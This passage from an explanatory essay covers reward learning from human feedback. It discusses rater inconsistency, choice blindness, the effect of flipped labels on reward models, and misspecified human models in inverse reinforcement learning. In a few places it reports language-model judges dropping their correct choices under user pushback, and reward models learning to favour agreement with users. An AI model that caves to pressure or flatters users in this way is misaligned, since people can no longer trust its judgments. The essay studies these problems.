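They applied the first check to PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot responses. Among 683 pairs of very similar items scored by the same person, they counted 136 in which the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. Only 65 of the 136 involved the same response to the same prompt, and giving different responses different scores isn't inconsistent. The best evidence of inconsistency comes from 44 pairs in which the prompt, response and model were all identical. One person scored "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a correct answer about burying a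 geocache 89 one time and 15 another.

Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They selected the cases for their large swings, so the cases show that such swings happen but not how often. The labels also depend on the researchers' view of the content. They call a swing a non-attitude when the response gives nobody a reason to have a preference, so every swing on a greeting or a thank-you was bound to fall into that class. Some swings could be due to carelessness, although Ghafouri and colleagues say that inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks.

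The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), which asked 100 people to rate how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for prompts that made the same request in different words and found three pairs. The same person's two ratings were within 15 points 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One rater gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another.

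If the ratings varied with ordinary bell-curve noise, wide enough to put 17% of pairs more than 30 points apart, only about half the pairs would fall within 15 points of each other. Most of the actual ratings were steadier than that, and a minority were very different.

The prompts may have differed in more than wording, though. Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each request, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept at most two of each. Two similar prompts may therefore differ in how harmful they are, which is what people were rating. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent.

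### Stricter raters and steadier raters

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moves mean ratings by over 13 points out of 100.

The more consistent half of the raters gave mean harm ratings 13.19 points higher than the less consistent half. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by about 6.6 points, half of that difference.

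The flips come from a simulation in which the researchers repeatedly drew panels of five raters and took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when the panels came from the consistent half and for 11 when they came from the inconsistent half. Seventeen out of 150 is 11%, so getting about 18.6% requires adding the two counts or dividing by a smaller number of prompts.

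The measure of consistency is a bigger problem, because it doesn't use repeated ratings. It divides the variance of all a person's ratings on one theme, such as self-harm, by the variance in random groups of that person's ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret a ratio well below 1 as a sign of stable preferences and a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent ones.

Suppose one rater gives 90 to every prompt that mentions self-harm, including a parent's question about what to lock away, and varies her ratings on other themes. Another rater gives the parent's question 5 and a request for instructions 95, and spreads her ratings just as widely on every other theme. The first has a ratio of 0 for self-harm and the second a ratio near 1. Yet the second may be more careful, and might give exactly the same ratings if asked again. The filter may therefore favour people who react to the topic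 over people who read the request, which could also explain why the raters it kept were stricter.

Even a perfect measure of consistency could not show who was right. Someone who rates every prompt 80 is completely consistent, like the person in the Dutch experiment who put every point in the red account. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that consistency is necessary but not sufficient, and leave open whether filtering produces better reward models. Showing that the stricter raters were right would require evidence from outside the ratings, such as an expert's assessment of what someone could do with the answer.

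### Defending a choice they didn't make

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether raters keep track of their own choices. Fifty people recruited through Prolific each compared 20 pairs of responses from a public Anthropic dataset. After ten of the comparisons, a new page showed the response they had picked and asked why it was better. On four of those pages, Wu secretly swapped in the other response, under the words "You selected this response as the better one."

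Participants noticed only 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%. In 42 cases, they gave reasons that fitted the response they had rejected. One person had picked an explanation that linked the name "morning star" to Venus. After the swap, they praised the "specific and accurate information" in the rival response, which calls Lucifer a planet. In another 69 cases, the reasons fitted the response they had originally picked, even though a different one was on the screen. The remaining 71 explanations were too vague to trace to either response.

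Psychologists call this failure *choice blindness*. It is good evidence that asking raters to explain their choices is a poor way to check them, but weaker evidence that the choices were arbitrary. The swap came after the choice, the page showed only one response, and nobody secretly replaces people's answers in ordinary rating work. The 69 explanations that fitted the original response suggest that many raters did have reasons. More worryingly, participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

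Wu also tested 15 language models as judges. When Wu calmly but falsely told them that they had picked the other response, nine almost always corrected the claim, while the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. The corrections may only show that a model can look up its earlier answer, which was still in the conversation. When that answer contained no reasons, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim 52% of the time, up from 1.5%, though six models still corrected it almost every time.

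Open disagreement had a much larger effect. When Wu correctly stated a model's choice but told it that the other response was much better, the median model switched 91% of the time. A judge that scores each pair once, without anyone disputing its choice, wouldn't face this pressure. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer judges may behave differently.

### How many wrong labels a reward model can absorb

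Wu then flipped a random share of the labels in the same dataset, which has 160,800 training comparisons, and trained reward models on the altered data. The standard measure of a reward model is its accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the model scores the rater's choice higher. The table shows how far accuracy fell for the smaller of Wu's two models. The last column gives the Bradley–Terry prediction for a pair whose reward gap would be 1 with no labels flipped.

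| Labels flipped | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Predicted reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.78 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 0.57 |
| 30% | 4.5 | 0.37 |
| 50% | 17.4 | 0 |

The average gap between picked and rejected responses halved when 16% of labels were wrong for the 86-million-parameter model and 33% for the 2-billion-parameter model. Accuracy changed little, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would miss most of the effect.

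Most of this follows from the formula. If raters prefer A to B 73% of the time, flipping 30% of the labels at random lowers that to 59%. The inferred gap shrinks, but A still comes first. Accuracy therefore holds up under random rater mistakes partly because the model still gets most of the ranking right. The smaller gap matters in step 4, where a fixed penalty has more effect relative to a weaker reward.

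When 50% of the labels are flipped, they contain no information, and choosing whichever of 64 responses the resulting reward model scored highest was no better than choosing one at random. (Wu judged quality with the reward model trained on unflipped labels.) The model trained on the flipped labels still gave the chosen responses higher scores as the number of options grew, so a developer who trusted those scores would think the selection was working. It also tended to rank longer responses higher.

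Labelling errors do more damage when they are concentrated on close calls. Flipping the 30% of labels on the closest pairs reversed 40% of the smaller model's preferences, compared with 20% when Wu flipped the same number at random. But this test reverses every close call, whereas a rater who was guessing would get about half of them right. Large errors in real datasets can also go unnoticed. Wu cites UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset in which correcting a scoring bug changed the preferred response in nearly half the examples. People found the bug months after the dataset's release, by inspecting the data by hand.

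### Disagreement, inconsistency and shared bias

The 56% agreement in Wu's study has at least two possible explanations. Perhaps everyone prefers the same response but picks it only two times in three, in which case two people agree 4/9 + 1/9 of the time, or 56%. Or perhaps everyone is consistent, but two thirds of people prefer one response and one third prefer the other. Two people picked at random then also agree 56% of the time. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model gives a reward gap of 0.69 in both cases.

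Collecting one label each from a million new raters wouldn't distinguish these cases. Asking each rater the same question twice would, because raters would repeat their choice 56% of the time in the first case and always in the second. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 rating job. Researchers could also ask raters to rank three or more responses. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof by Qin and colleagues that pairwise comparisons alone cannot identify hidden types of rater.

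| Problem | Example | Effect of more labels |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency within one person | She picks the response she prefers two times in three | The errors average out if they are independent |
| Disagreement between people | Two thirds want short answers and one third want long ones | The size of the split becomes clearer, but not whom to please |
| Shared bias | Most raters favour answers that agree with the user | The wrong estimate becomes more precise |

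Collecting more ratings helps only when raters have a preference but express it inconsistently. If they have no preference between two greetings, their average scores will either be the same or differ because of something irrelevant, such as length.

Disagreement between raters is partly systematic in Li and colleagues' data. People with more experience of online toxicity rated prompts as more harmful, and more educated people rated them as less harmful. These and other traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the researchers included interactions between traits. Still, safety models predicted people's ratings better after the researchers adapted them to individual raters.

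Raters sometimes disagree because they interpret the question differently. When asked which response is more helpful, one rater may look for information, another for emotional support and a third for something she can act on. Each may answer consistently, so repeating the question won't reveal the problem, but asking a clearer one would fix it.

Shared bias is the most serious of these problems for a reward model because all the raters err in the same direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) cites one documented case, Sharma and colleagues' finding that people tend to prefer responses that match the user's views. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also suggest that raters under sustained strain, for example from reading distressing material, may come to favour responses that offer immediate comfort.

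A bias among some raters would carry over into the learned reward and the AI's outputs. For example, if 20% of labels come from strained raters who are 15 percentage points more likely to pick the comforting response, a pair that should split 50–50 splits 53–47, however many labels the developer collects. The reward gap is then 0.12 instead of 0, and at λ = 0.1 step 4 multiplies the odds of the comforting response by 3.3. Shared working conditions also reduce the information a large workforce provides. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

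These numbers are assumptions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no data on raters' states, and most of the evidence they cite about strain comes from content moderation, which is a different job. Testing their most direct prediction, that the preference for comfort grows with exposure, would require companies' private records. The arithmetic is sound for any bias that raters share, but it isn't known whether they share this one.

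### The case for keeping the standard model

Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, argue that models of human feedback should be personal, contextual and dynamic. A novice who can't demonstrate a task well may still be able to judge how well it is done, a doctor may check an AI system's answer more carefully than a casual user would, and anyone's energy and knowledge change over a session. Their paper calls for research and reports no experiment. They say researchers use simple models mainly to keep learning tractable, and they expect more realistic models to make learning harder.

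If a model works, its tractability is a good reason to use it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) acknowledges Lindner and El-Assady's criticism but describes the noisy-optimal model of feedback as widely used and useful in practice. Many comparisons are between a clearly better response and a clearly worse one, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably have stable preferences in those cases. They also accept that if someone picks A over B in 75% of contexts, a developer can reasonably treat this as a weak preference and train on it. In Wu's experiment, random errors ruined the ranking only when they were very common.

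Defenders can also extend the model, for instance by giving each rater or each comparison its own β, an approach that a later section covers. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that extra parameters don't separate a weak preference from no preference. A rater torn between two good answers and a rater who doesn't care both pick each answer half the time, but a developer might want to ask the torn rater more questions and ignore the indifferent one.

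The practical success of reward models is strong evidence that they capture much of what raters approve of. It is weaker evidence about what people want, because developers often measure success by asking similar people to rate the new model's responses. If raters favour agreement with the user, a model that learned to agree more would also score better on that test.

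## What happens when systematic error is read as noise

A systematic error recurs in the same direction, so it doesn't cancel out as random errors do when an observer collects more behaviour. An observer who models it as noise counts every repetition as fresh evidence of what the person wants. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. They point out that a model could predict his smoking very well and still fail to identify what he values.

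### Ten cigarettes

Suppose the observer is choosing between two hypotheses about this man. Either smoking is worth 1 more to him than abstaining, or abstaining is worth 1 more than smoking. At β = 2, the noisy-optimal model gives a cigarette a probability of 88% under the first hypothesis and 12% under the second. The ratio is $e^2$, or about 7.4, so each cigarette multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by 7.4 and each refusal divides them by 7.4. If he smokes on $k$ occasions out of $n$, the odds change by a factor of

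$$e^{2(2k-n)}.$$

The model correctly describes a man who prefers to abstain from smoking but slips at random 12% of the time. In ten occasions he smokes about once, and the nine refusals outweigh the one cigarette, giving odds of nearly 9 million to 1 that he prefers abstaining. Over 10,000 occasions, the rate at which he smokes will almost certainly be within one percentage point of 12%. At β = 2, a rate of 12% implies a reward gap of 1 in favour of abstaining, which is correct.

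An addicted man might also prefer abstaining by 1 but smoke every time. Ten cigarettes would multiply the odds that he prefers smoking by a factor of $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. An observer who started with odds of a million to one that he wanted to quit would end with odds of 485 to 1 that he wanted to smoke. If he then visited a stop-smoking clinic, and the observer treated the visit as one more choice of the same kind, the factor would fall only to 66 million.

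The calculation goes wrong because it treats the ten cigarettes as ten independent choices, when one addiction caused them all. The error can mislead the observer even if it doesn't occur every time. A man who gives in on 60% of occasions will seem to prefer smoking by 0.2. If he gives in on 40%, the observer correctly infers that he prefers not to smoke, but estimates the gap as 0.2 instead of 1.

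Less serious habits cause the same problem. Steinhardt and Evans suggest that IRL might infer that someone who keeps forgetting her passwords intends to keep resetting them.

### Inferring β from the same cigarettes

The observer could also try to infer β, since a lower β makes each cigarette weaker evidence. This makes the observer less confident but doesn't change the conclusion. Each cigarette multiplies the odds that the person prefers smoking by $e^\beta$, which is greater than 1 for every positive β, so an observer who averages over any set of positive values will still lean towards concluding that the person prefers to smoke.

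For example, suppose the observer thinks β is equally likely to be 0.2 or 2. After ten cigarettes, the odds in favour of smoking have risen by a factor of about 830, far less than 485 million but still misleading. The observer is also now 99% sure that β is 2. The man's addiction has raised the estimate of his rationality because doing the same thing every time looks like choosing carefully.

If a smoker prefers to abstain, the noisy-optimal model can't assign more than a 50% probability to his smoking any given cigarette, whatever positive value β takes. If he usually smokes anyway, the model is misspecified for him, meaning that no setting of its parameters fits both what he wants and what he does.

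### Three biased labels for each correct one

The same problem affects comparison feedback. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) simulated raters who compared a correct answer with one that reflected a known cognitive bias. In a well-known example of such a bias, most people who read about Linda, a former student activist, judge it more likely that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller, which cannot be true.

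The team trained a reward model on the simulated labels and used it to train a small language model. Before this training, the language model answered 42.4% of the test questions correctly. Its accuracy rose to 47.9% when the labels favoured each kind of answer equally often, but fell to 1.8% when three out of four labels favoured the biased answer. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a three-to-one split implies that the biased answer's reward is 1.1 higher, and a language model trained to score highly will then give that answer almost every time.

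Horter and colleagues also tried lower fixed values of β, but these made little difference because changing β only rescales the reward gap. Accuracy rose to 67.6% only when they lowered β selectively, for comparisons that another language model judged likely to be biased. That required information from outside the labels. They used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct the judge, and for the four biases where the judge's accuracy stayed below 55%, the method gained at most one percentage point. The experiment involved no human raters, and its questions had correct answers, which questions about what people want often don't have.

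### Nine days to write a paper

In 2017 Steinhardt and Evans worked through a case in which the observer becomes confident of something false and then abandons it for the wrong reason. Alice has nine days to write a paper. Each day she can work, which completes the paper but carries a penalty of 1, or wait, which carries no penalty. Completing the paper by the end of the ninth day earns a reward $R$, minus a tiny penalty that grows with each day of delay. The observer knows the penalty for working and infers $R$ and the amount of softmax noise together.

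A perfect planner would work on the first day if $R$ was large enough to justify the effort, and otherwise would never work. Alice waits eight days and works on the ninth, as people who care about a deadline often do.

After she had waited six days, the observer was very confident that $R$ was below 1, meaning that the paper wasn't worth the work to her. When she finished it on the last day, the average estimate of $R$ returned almost to its starting value.

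A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose Alice is equally likely to want the paper done or not. Suppose also that she is equally likely to be someone who picks the best action 9,999 times in 10,000 or someone who decides by tossing a coin each day.

| What the observer has seen | Probability that she wants the paper done | Probability that she tosses a coin |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 50% |
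| Six days of waiting | 1.5% | 3% |
| Eight days of waiting | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Eight days of waiting, then work | 49% | 98% |

During the first eight days, the best explanation is that she chooses reliably and doesn't want the paper done. Someone like that would work on the ninth day only one time in 10,000, so when she does work, the observer switches to the explanation that she decides by tossing a coin. A coin-tosser behaves the same way whether or not she cares about the paper, so her behaviour over the nine days is no longer evidence of what she wants, and the observer returns to roughly the even odds it began with. It also expects her to behave randomly when she gets her next deadline, though she may well do exactly the same again.

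The late correction would not help Alice if an AI system had already acted on the day 6 estimate, for instance by filling her remaining evenings with other things. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) also found, in simulations of several biases, that treating a biased person as noisily rational could be worse than making no inference.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who loses sleep over a deadline and then misses it. Most people would assume that the student underestimated how long the paper would take. The noisy-optimal model gives no reason to prefer this to the opposite explanation, that the student overestimated the time needed and wanted to finish even later.

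Steinhardt and Evans reran the procrastination case with a human model that allowed for *hyperbolic discounting*, which multiplies a reward or cost $d$ days away by $1/(1+kd)$. The multiplier falls steeply at first and then flattens out. As Evans and colleagues illustrate, someone who discounts this way may choose $100 now over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

Hyperbolic discounting can produce Alice's behaviour without any noise. Let $k = 1$ and $R = 2.4$, ignore the tiny cost of delay, and suppose that the reward arrives the day after she works. Working today is then worth −1 + 2.4/2 = 0.2 to her, while working tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 2.4/3 = 0.3. She decides to work tomorrow, and sincerely expects to. Each morning the two values are the same, so she keeps putting the work off until the ninth day, when she can no longer delay. She then works, because working is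 worth 0.2 and not working is worth 0.

When the observer's model included procrastination, the observer never became confident that Alice didn't care. This is a modest improvement. Six days of waiting fit both someone who doesn't care and someone who cares but procrastinates, so the observer kept both possibilities open. Steinhardt and Evans note that a longer deadline would increase the difference between the two models. A later section covers such models in more detail.

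### Ninety-nine dull days

Alice's last day at least surprised the observer, but in a longer record one surprise may count for very little. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. An observer that thinks the person enjoys boring tasks will predict their actions correctly on 99% of days. An observer that understands the goal could in principle get every day right, but if it wrongly expects the person to take two days off, its accuracy is 98%, and the wrong reward function looks better.

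Scoring the models by the probability they gave to each action penalises confident mistakes, but it can still favour the first observer. Suppose the first observer gives the boring task a probability of 99% every day, and so gives her actual behaviour on day 100 a probability of only 1%. To match its overall score, the second observer must give her actual behaviour a probability of about 94.6% on each of the 100 days. Someone who knows why she is working, but not which days she will take off, could easily fall short of that.

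The mistake shows up when circumstances change. If a shortcut to the goal appears on day 40, the first observer will predict that she will keep doing the boring task. An AI system that made the same inference and tried to help her might find other boring tasks for her to do.

The details of the student's work might reveal her goal. A student who reads for pleasure will wander from topic to topic, while one with an exam coming will keep to the syllabus. Steinhardt and Evans think this is a reasonable objection, but they warn that models that include an underlying mechanism don't always predict better than models that leave it out. Their example is language modelling, where programs that treated a sentence as a chain of words outperformed programs built around its grammatical structure. The structure mattered for too few words to make up for the errors from modelling it. They suggest giving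 extra weight to the predictions most closely tied to the reward, such as what the student does on day 100, although someone has to identify those predictions.

### A driver who overlooks the ice

An experiment in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) shows how IRL fits behaviour caused by a bias that its human model leaves out. The experiment uses a simple driving task on a grid. Reaching the destination earns 100 points, hitting a traffic cone loses 10, and hitting a parked car loses 100 and ends the trip. Driving on ice carries no penalty, but the car has a 40% chance of slipping sideways, possibly into something else.

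The simulated driver has limited attention. Before each trip, it chooses which objects on the road to keep in mind, losing 1 point for each, and then plans the best route as if the road contained only those objects. It weighs how useful each selection would be for planning, but it also has biases towards or against noticing each kind of object. With a moderate bias against noticing ice, it sometimes drives over patches that a fully attentive driver would avoid.

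Banerjee and colleagues recorded 100 trips by such a driver and gave them to an IRL procedure. To simplify the task, they also supplied the true rewards for the destination, cones and parked cars. The procedure could adjust a bonus for driving on ice, a separate bonus for ice between cones, β, the rate of purely random actions and the discount factor. The driver did not like ice, but the procedure could not represent a failure to notice it. It could explain the icy routes only by assigning them a false reward or by attributing them to noise or discounting.

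Even with this freedom, the best fit was poor. The fitted driver behaved more erratically than the original driver and sometimes failed to reach the destination. The original crossed two patches of ice between the cones about equally often, whereas the fitted driver crossed the first and largely avoided the second.

*Attention-aware inverse planning* takes the reward function as known and infers the biases in attention instead. If $\zeta$ is a trip, $C$ a selection of objects and $\lambda$ the strength of the biases, the method looks for the $\lambda$ that makes the recorded trips most probable, using

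$$P(\zeta \mid \lambda) = \sum_C P(\zeta \mid C)\, P(C \mid \lambda).$$

For every possible selection, the observer works out how likely the trip would be if the driver had planned with only those objects in mind. It then averages these probabilities, giving more weight to selections that a driver with those biases would be more likely to make.

In tests on 1,000 simulated drivers, the method recovered biases about ice and cones well. It recovered biases about parked cars less well, because overlooking one has such bad consequences that even a driver biased against noticing them will usually take them into account. The team then applied a version of the method to ten real traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo. The surrounding cars followed their recorded paths, but the drivers whose biases the method inferred were again simulated. About 12 minutes of driving was enough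 to estimate each driver's biases.

We can't yet conclude much about human drivers from these results. The simulated drivers followed the same model of attention that the method assumes, which gives it a large advantage over IRL. Banerjee and colleagues also chose the road layout to show that IRL could fail, so the comparison doesn't measure how often it would. Their method also has to be given the reward function, so the results don't show whether an observer could simultaneously infer what a driver wants and what she overlooks.

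### When better prediction would expose the error

A false reward function may eventually make bad predictions, which the observer can then use to correct it. The driving experiment partly supports this, since anyone who compared the fitted driver's routes with the original's would see that something was wrong. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) provides wider support. In its experiments, the inferred rewards became more accurate as the human model came closer to real behaviour, although the paper also proves that tiny errors in the model can in theory cause large errors in the reward.

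But better prediction exposes the error only if the observer sees situations in which the competing explanations predict different behaviour. Someone who enjoys boring work and someone with a goal act the same way for the first 99 days, but a short cut would distinguish them at once. A useful test for Alice would be to offer on Monday to block her favourite websites on Tuesday. She might accept if she wants to write the paper and expects to be tempted, but she would have no reason to accept if she didn't care about the paper. Collecting more days of waiting would only make the wrong answer look more certain.

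The observer also has to restrict the reward function because, as Rawat and Rust point out, an unrestricted one can fit any behaviour. Banerjee and colleagues allowed only two extra rewards, both for ice, and the fit was visibly bad. If they had allowed a separate reward for every action in every state, the model would have fit the behaviour and they would have had no warning that it was wrong.

When a prediction fails, the observer has to consider that its model of the human may be wrong. Alice's observer made a very bad prediction on day nine and attributed the error to noise. Dragan's advice to treat a low β as a reason to doubt the model would have helped there, but not with the smoker, whose perfectly regular habit leads the observer to infer a high β.

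Observing someone in a wide range of situations may not be enough to reveal some systematic errors. Steinhardt and Evans describe a long-term smoker, Bob, who would go on smoking even if a treatment existed that worked for everyone. He may be in denial about the health risks, or may believe that he would start again whatever he did. The theory that Bob values smoking accurately predicts what he does in all these situations, so there is no reason to drop it for the sake of better predictions. Steinhardt and Evans still think that an AI system assisting Bob should avoid promoting his habit, for example by not offering him cigarettes at random moments.

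They argue that people judge cases like Bob's by drawing on what they know about addiction, which is hard to write down as a formal assumption. As one alternative, they discuss giving more weight to choices that someone makes after long thought, expert advice or a trial period. An observer might then give one careful conversation with a doctor more weight than a thousand cigarettes. But the observer would have to choose that weighting before looking at Bob's behaviour, because the cigarettes fit either theory.

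## How wrong the human model can be before the inferred reward fails

Adding addiction or procrastination to a model of human behaviour makes it more accurate, but it remains an approximation. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remark that a complete account of how people's desires lead to their behaviour would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science. They expect every human model to be somewhat wrong, except perhaps in very narrow domains. It therefore matters whether a slightly wrong model leads to a slightly wrong reward function or a useless one.

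### What counts as close enough

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define when an observer with a wrong human model can still infer a good enough reward function. Let $f$ be the observer's assumed human model, which maps each reward function to a policy, and let $g$ be the true mapping from the person's reward function to her policy. If her true reward function is $R^*$, the observer sees the policy $g(R^*)$ and looks for a reward function $R_H$ with $f(R_H) = g(R^*)$. This assumes unlimited data, so that the observer knows her policy exactly.

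The model $f$ is *robust to misspecification* with $g$ if four conditions hold:

1. Whenever $f(R_1) = g(R_2)$, the reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$ are equivalent. Whatever the observer infers is then as good as the truth.
2. Whenever $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$, the two are also equivalent, so the observer would get the right answer if its model were correct.
3. $f$ can produce every policy that $g$ can produce, so the observer never sees behaviour that its model rules out.
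4. $f$ and $g$ differ for at least one reward function. Otherwise nothing is misspecified.

Whether two reward functions count as equivalent depends on what the AI system will do with them. If it will only carry out the best policy, they need to have the same optimal policies. If it may have to choose between second-best policies, they need to rank all policies in the same order. Suppose a commuter can get home in 26 minutes by motorway, 30 by the back road or 40 through the town centre. A system whose reward function ranks the last two in the wrong order will still choose the motorway, but it will choose the town centre if she asks to avoid motorways.

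Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions rank all policies the same way exactly when some combination of these changes turns one into the other:

- multiplying every reward by the same positive number
- moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping its average the same, such as giving the motorway −26 every day instead of −20 on good days and −50 on bad ones
- *potential shaping*, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state. With $\gamma = 1$, this is like paying the commuter 5 when she enters a street and charging her 5 when she leaves it.

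### Which errors each model tolerates

| Assumed human model | Errors that leave the optimal policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimality | None | None |
| Noisy-optimal | Any, if she sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong β |
| Causal entropy | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong weight on entropy |

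An observer who assumes that a person acts optimally infers a reward function under which her observed actions are the best ones. This reward function is correct only if she really did act optimally, as the model assumes. Even then, the observer can't recover her full ranking of the actions, because someone who always takes the best action never shows which of the others she would prefer.

The noisy-optimal model does much better. An observer who uses it assumes that the commuter's most frequent action in each state is the best one, so the inferred optimal policy is right whenever that assumption is true, however strange the rest of her behaviour is. Suppose she makes ε-greedy errors, taking the motorway 80% of the time and each of the other two routes 10%. The softmax is the wrong model for her, but the observer still infers that the motorway is best. The observer also wrongly infers that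 the back road and the town centre are equally good, when they differ by ten minutes.

This result is reassuring about unusual kinds of noise but not about systematic errors. Its one condition is that the person's most likely action is the best one in every state. The smoker who wants to quit but smokes on 60% of occasions breaks this condition, and a person who meets it in nearly every state may still fail it in a few.

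In the causal entropy model, Ziebart's 2010 version, the person maximises her reward plus a bonus for keeping her own choices varied. Skalse and Abate place it between the other two models. A person who follows it can prefer a worse action because it leaves her more options. Suppose one road leads to two equally good routes, and another leads to a single route that is better by 0.5. If the bonus has a weight of 1, having two routes is worth an extra 0.69, so she takes the worse road 55% of the time. An observer who applied the step-by-step softmax to her would wrongly infer that this road is the better one, even though both models describe a person as noisily optimal.

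### Wrong discount rates, maps and menus

The observer can also be wrong about how the person weighs the future or how the world works. Suppose a discount factor of 0.9 per step would serve her best, but she acts on one of 0.5. She takes a reward of 2 now over a reward of 10 three steps away, because the discounted value of the later reward is only 1.25. An observer who assumes 0.9 concludes that the later reward can't be more than 2.74 before discounting. An AI system that used this estimate would keep choosing the 2 for her, although the later reward's discounted value at 0.9 is 7.29.

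Skalse and Abate prove that none of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong transition function. Any error, however small, changes the optimal policies for some reward function. For discounting, the only exception is a world where the person's actions don't affect what happens next. They found the result surprising because researchers usually choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. They also point out that robustness here requires the inferred reward to have exactly the same optimal policies as the true one. If the assumed discount factor is close to the real one, the policies will presumably be similar. And if the observer knows that only one event carries reward, a wrong discount factor may do no harm.

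Their analysis also shows that no standard model guarantees the right optimal policies once the transition function changes, even if the model of the person is perfect. For example, a reward of −26 for the motorway every day fits the commuter's behaviour as well as −20 on good days and −50 on bad ones. If roadworks then cause a jam every day, the motorway still has a higher reward under the flat −26 than the 30-minute back road, and taking it gets her home 20 minutes later. An observer can avoid this error by assuming that each minute has the same reward everywhere, but it can't infer that assumption from her behaviour.

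The observer may also be wrong about which options the person had. Freedman, Shah and Dragan call this error *choice set misspecification*, and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites their finding that it can be catastrophic. Suppose a woman orders fish on five evenings at a restaurant that has run out of steak, and the observer has seen only the printed menu. If the observer is deciding whether she prefers fish by 1 unit of reward or steak by 1 unit, then at β = 2 the five orders multiply the odds in favour of fish by about 22,000, even though she could not have ordered steak. The opposite mistake does less damage here, because an observer who wrongly thinks the steak has run out learns nothing about whether she likes it.

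### Measuring the size of the error

The definition of robustness treats two reward functions as either equivalent or not, so a tiny error counts the same as a disastrous one. In their 2024 paper on sensitivity, Skalse and Abate instead call a model ε-robust if the inferred reward is always within distance ε of the true one.

Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions with a measure called STARC. It removes potential shaping and shifts between outcomes by choosing the smallest equivalent version of each reward function, scales both to the same length, and takes half the distance between them. The result is 0 if the two reward functions rank all policies the same way, and it can't exceed 1. They don't just subtract one reward function from the other because that can mislead. For example, multiplying every reward by 1,000 moves a reward function a long way without changing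 which policies are better, while a very small reward function and its negative are close together even though they rank all policies in opposite orders.

They conclude that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors in the inferred reward, as measured by STARC distance. For example, suppose someone slightly prefers tea and would pick it 50.5% of the time, but a small habit that the observer's model leaves out lowers this to 49.5%. At β = 1, the observer infers that coffee is better by 0.02, when in fact tea is better by 0.02. A change of one percentage point in behaviour has produced a STARC distance of 1, the largest possible.

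How much this matters depends on why her choices were so evenly split. If she hardly cares which drink she gets, serving her coffee does little harm. But the observer can infer only the product of β and the reward gap from her choices, so she may care a great deal and choose almost at random. The same one-point habit would then lead the observer to serve her the drink she likes much less.

### A bound on the error

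*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. But it first proves that when actions are continuous, such as how hard to press a pedal, a tiny error in the observer's model of a person can lead to a huge error in the inferred reward.

In an example from Hong and colleagues, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ represents her preference, from low numbers at 0 to high numbers at 1. She follows the noisy-optimal model except when θ is very close to 0, when she greatly overvalues a tiny interval next to 1. The interval can be so narrow that she picks from it far less than 1% of the time, so her behaviour is almost indistinguishable from the model's predictions. But if the only recorded choice comes from that interval, the observer concludes that θ is about 1, the opposite of her real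 preference. The general proof also places the bias exactly on the recorded actions. Hong and colleagues consider such a coincidence unlikely in practice, which seems right.

Their positive result measures the error in the human model by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. This is the average, over the actions the person really takes, of the logarithm of their true probability divided by their modelled probability. It is 0 for a perfect model. If she always takes the same one of two actions and the model has her tossing a coin, it is 0.69. Under two assumptions,

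$$\text{expected squared error in } \theta \;\le\; \frac{2}{c} \times \text{average divergence},$$

where the average is over the states she visits. Halving the divergence therefore halves the bound.

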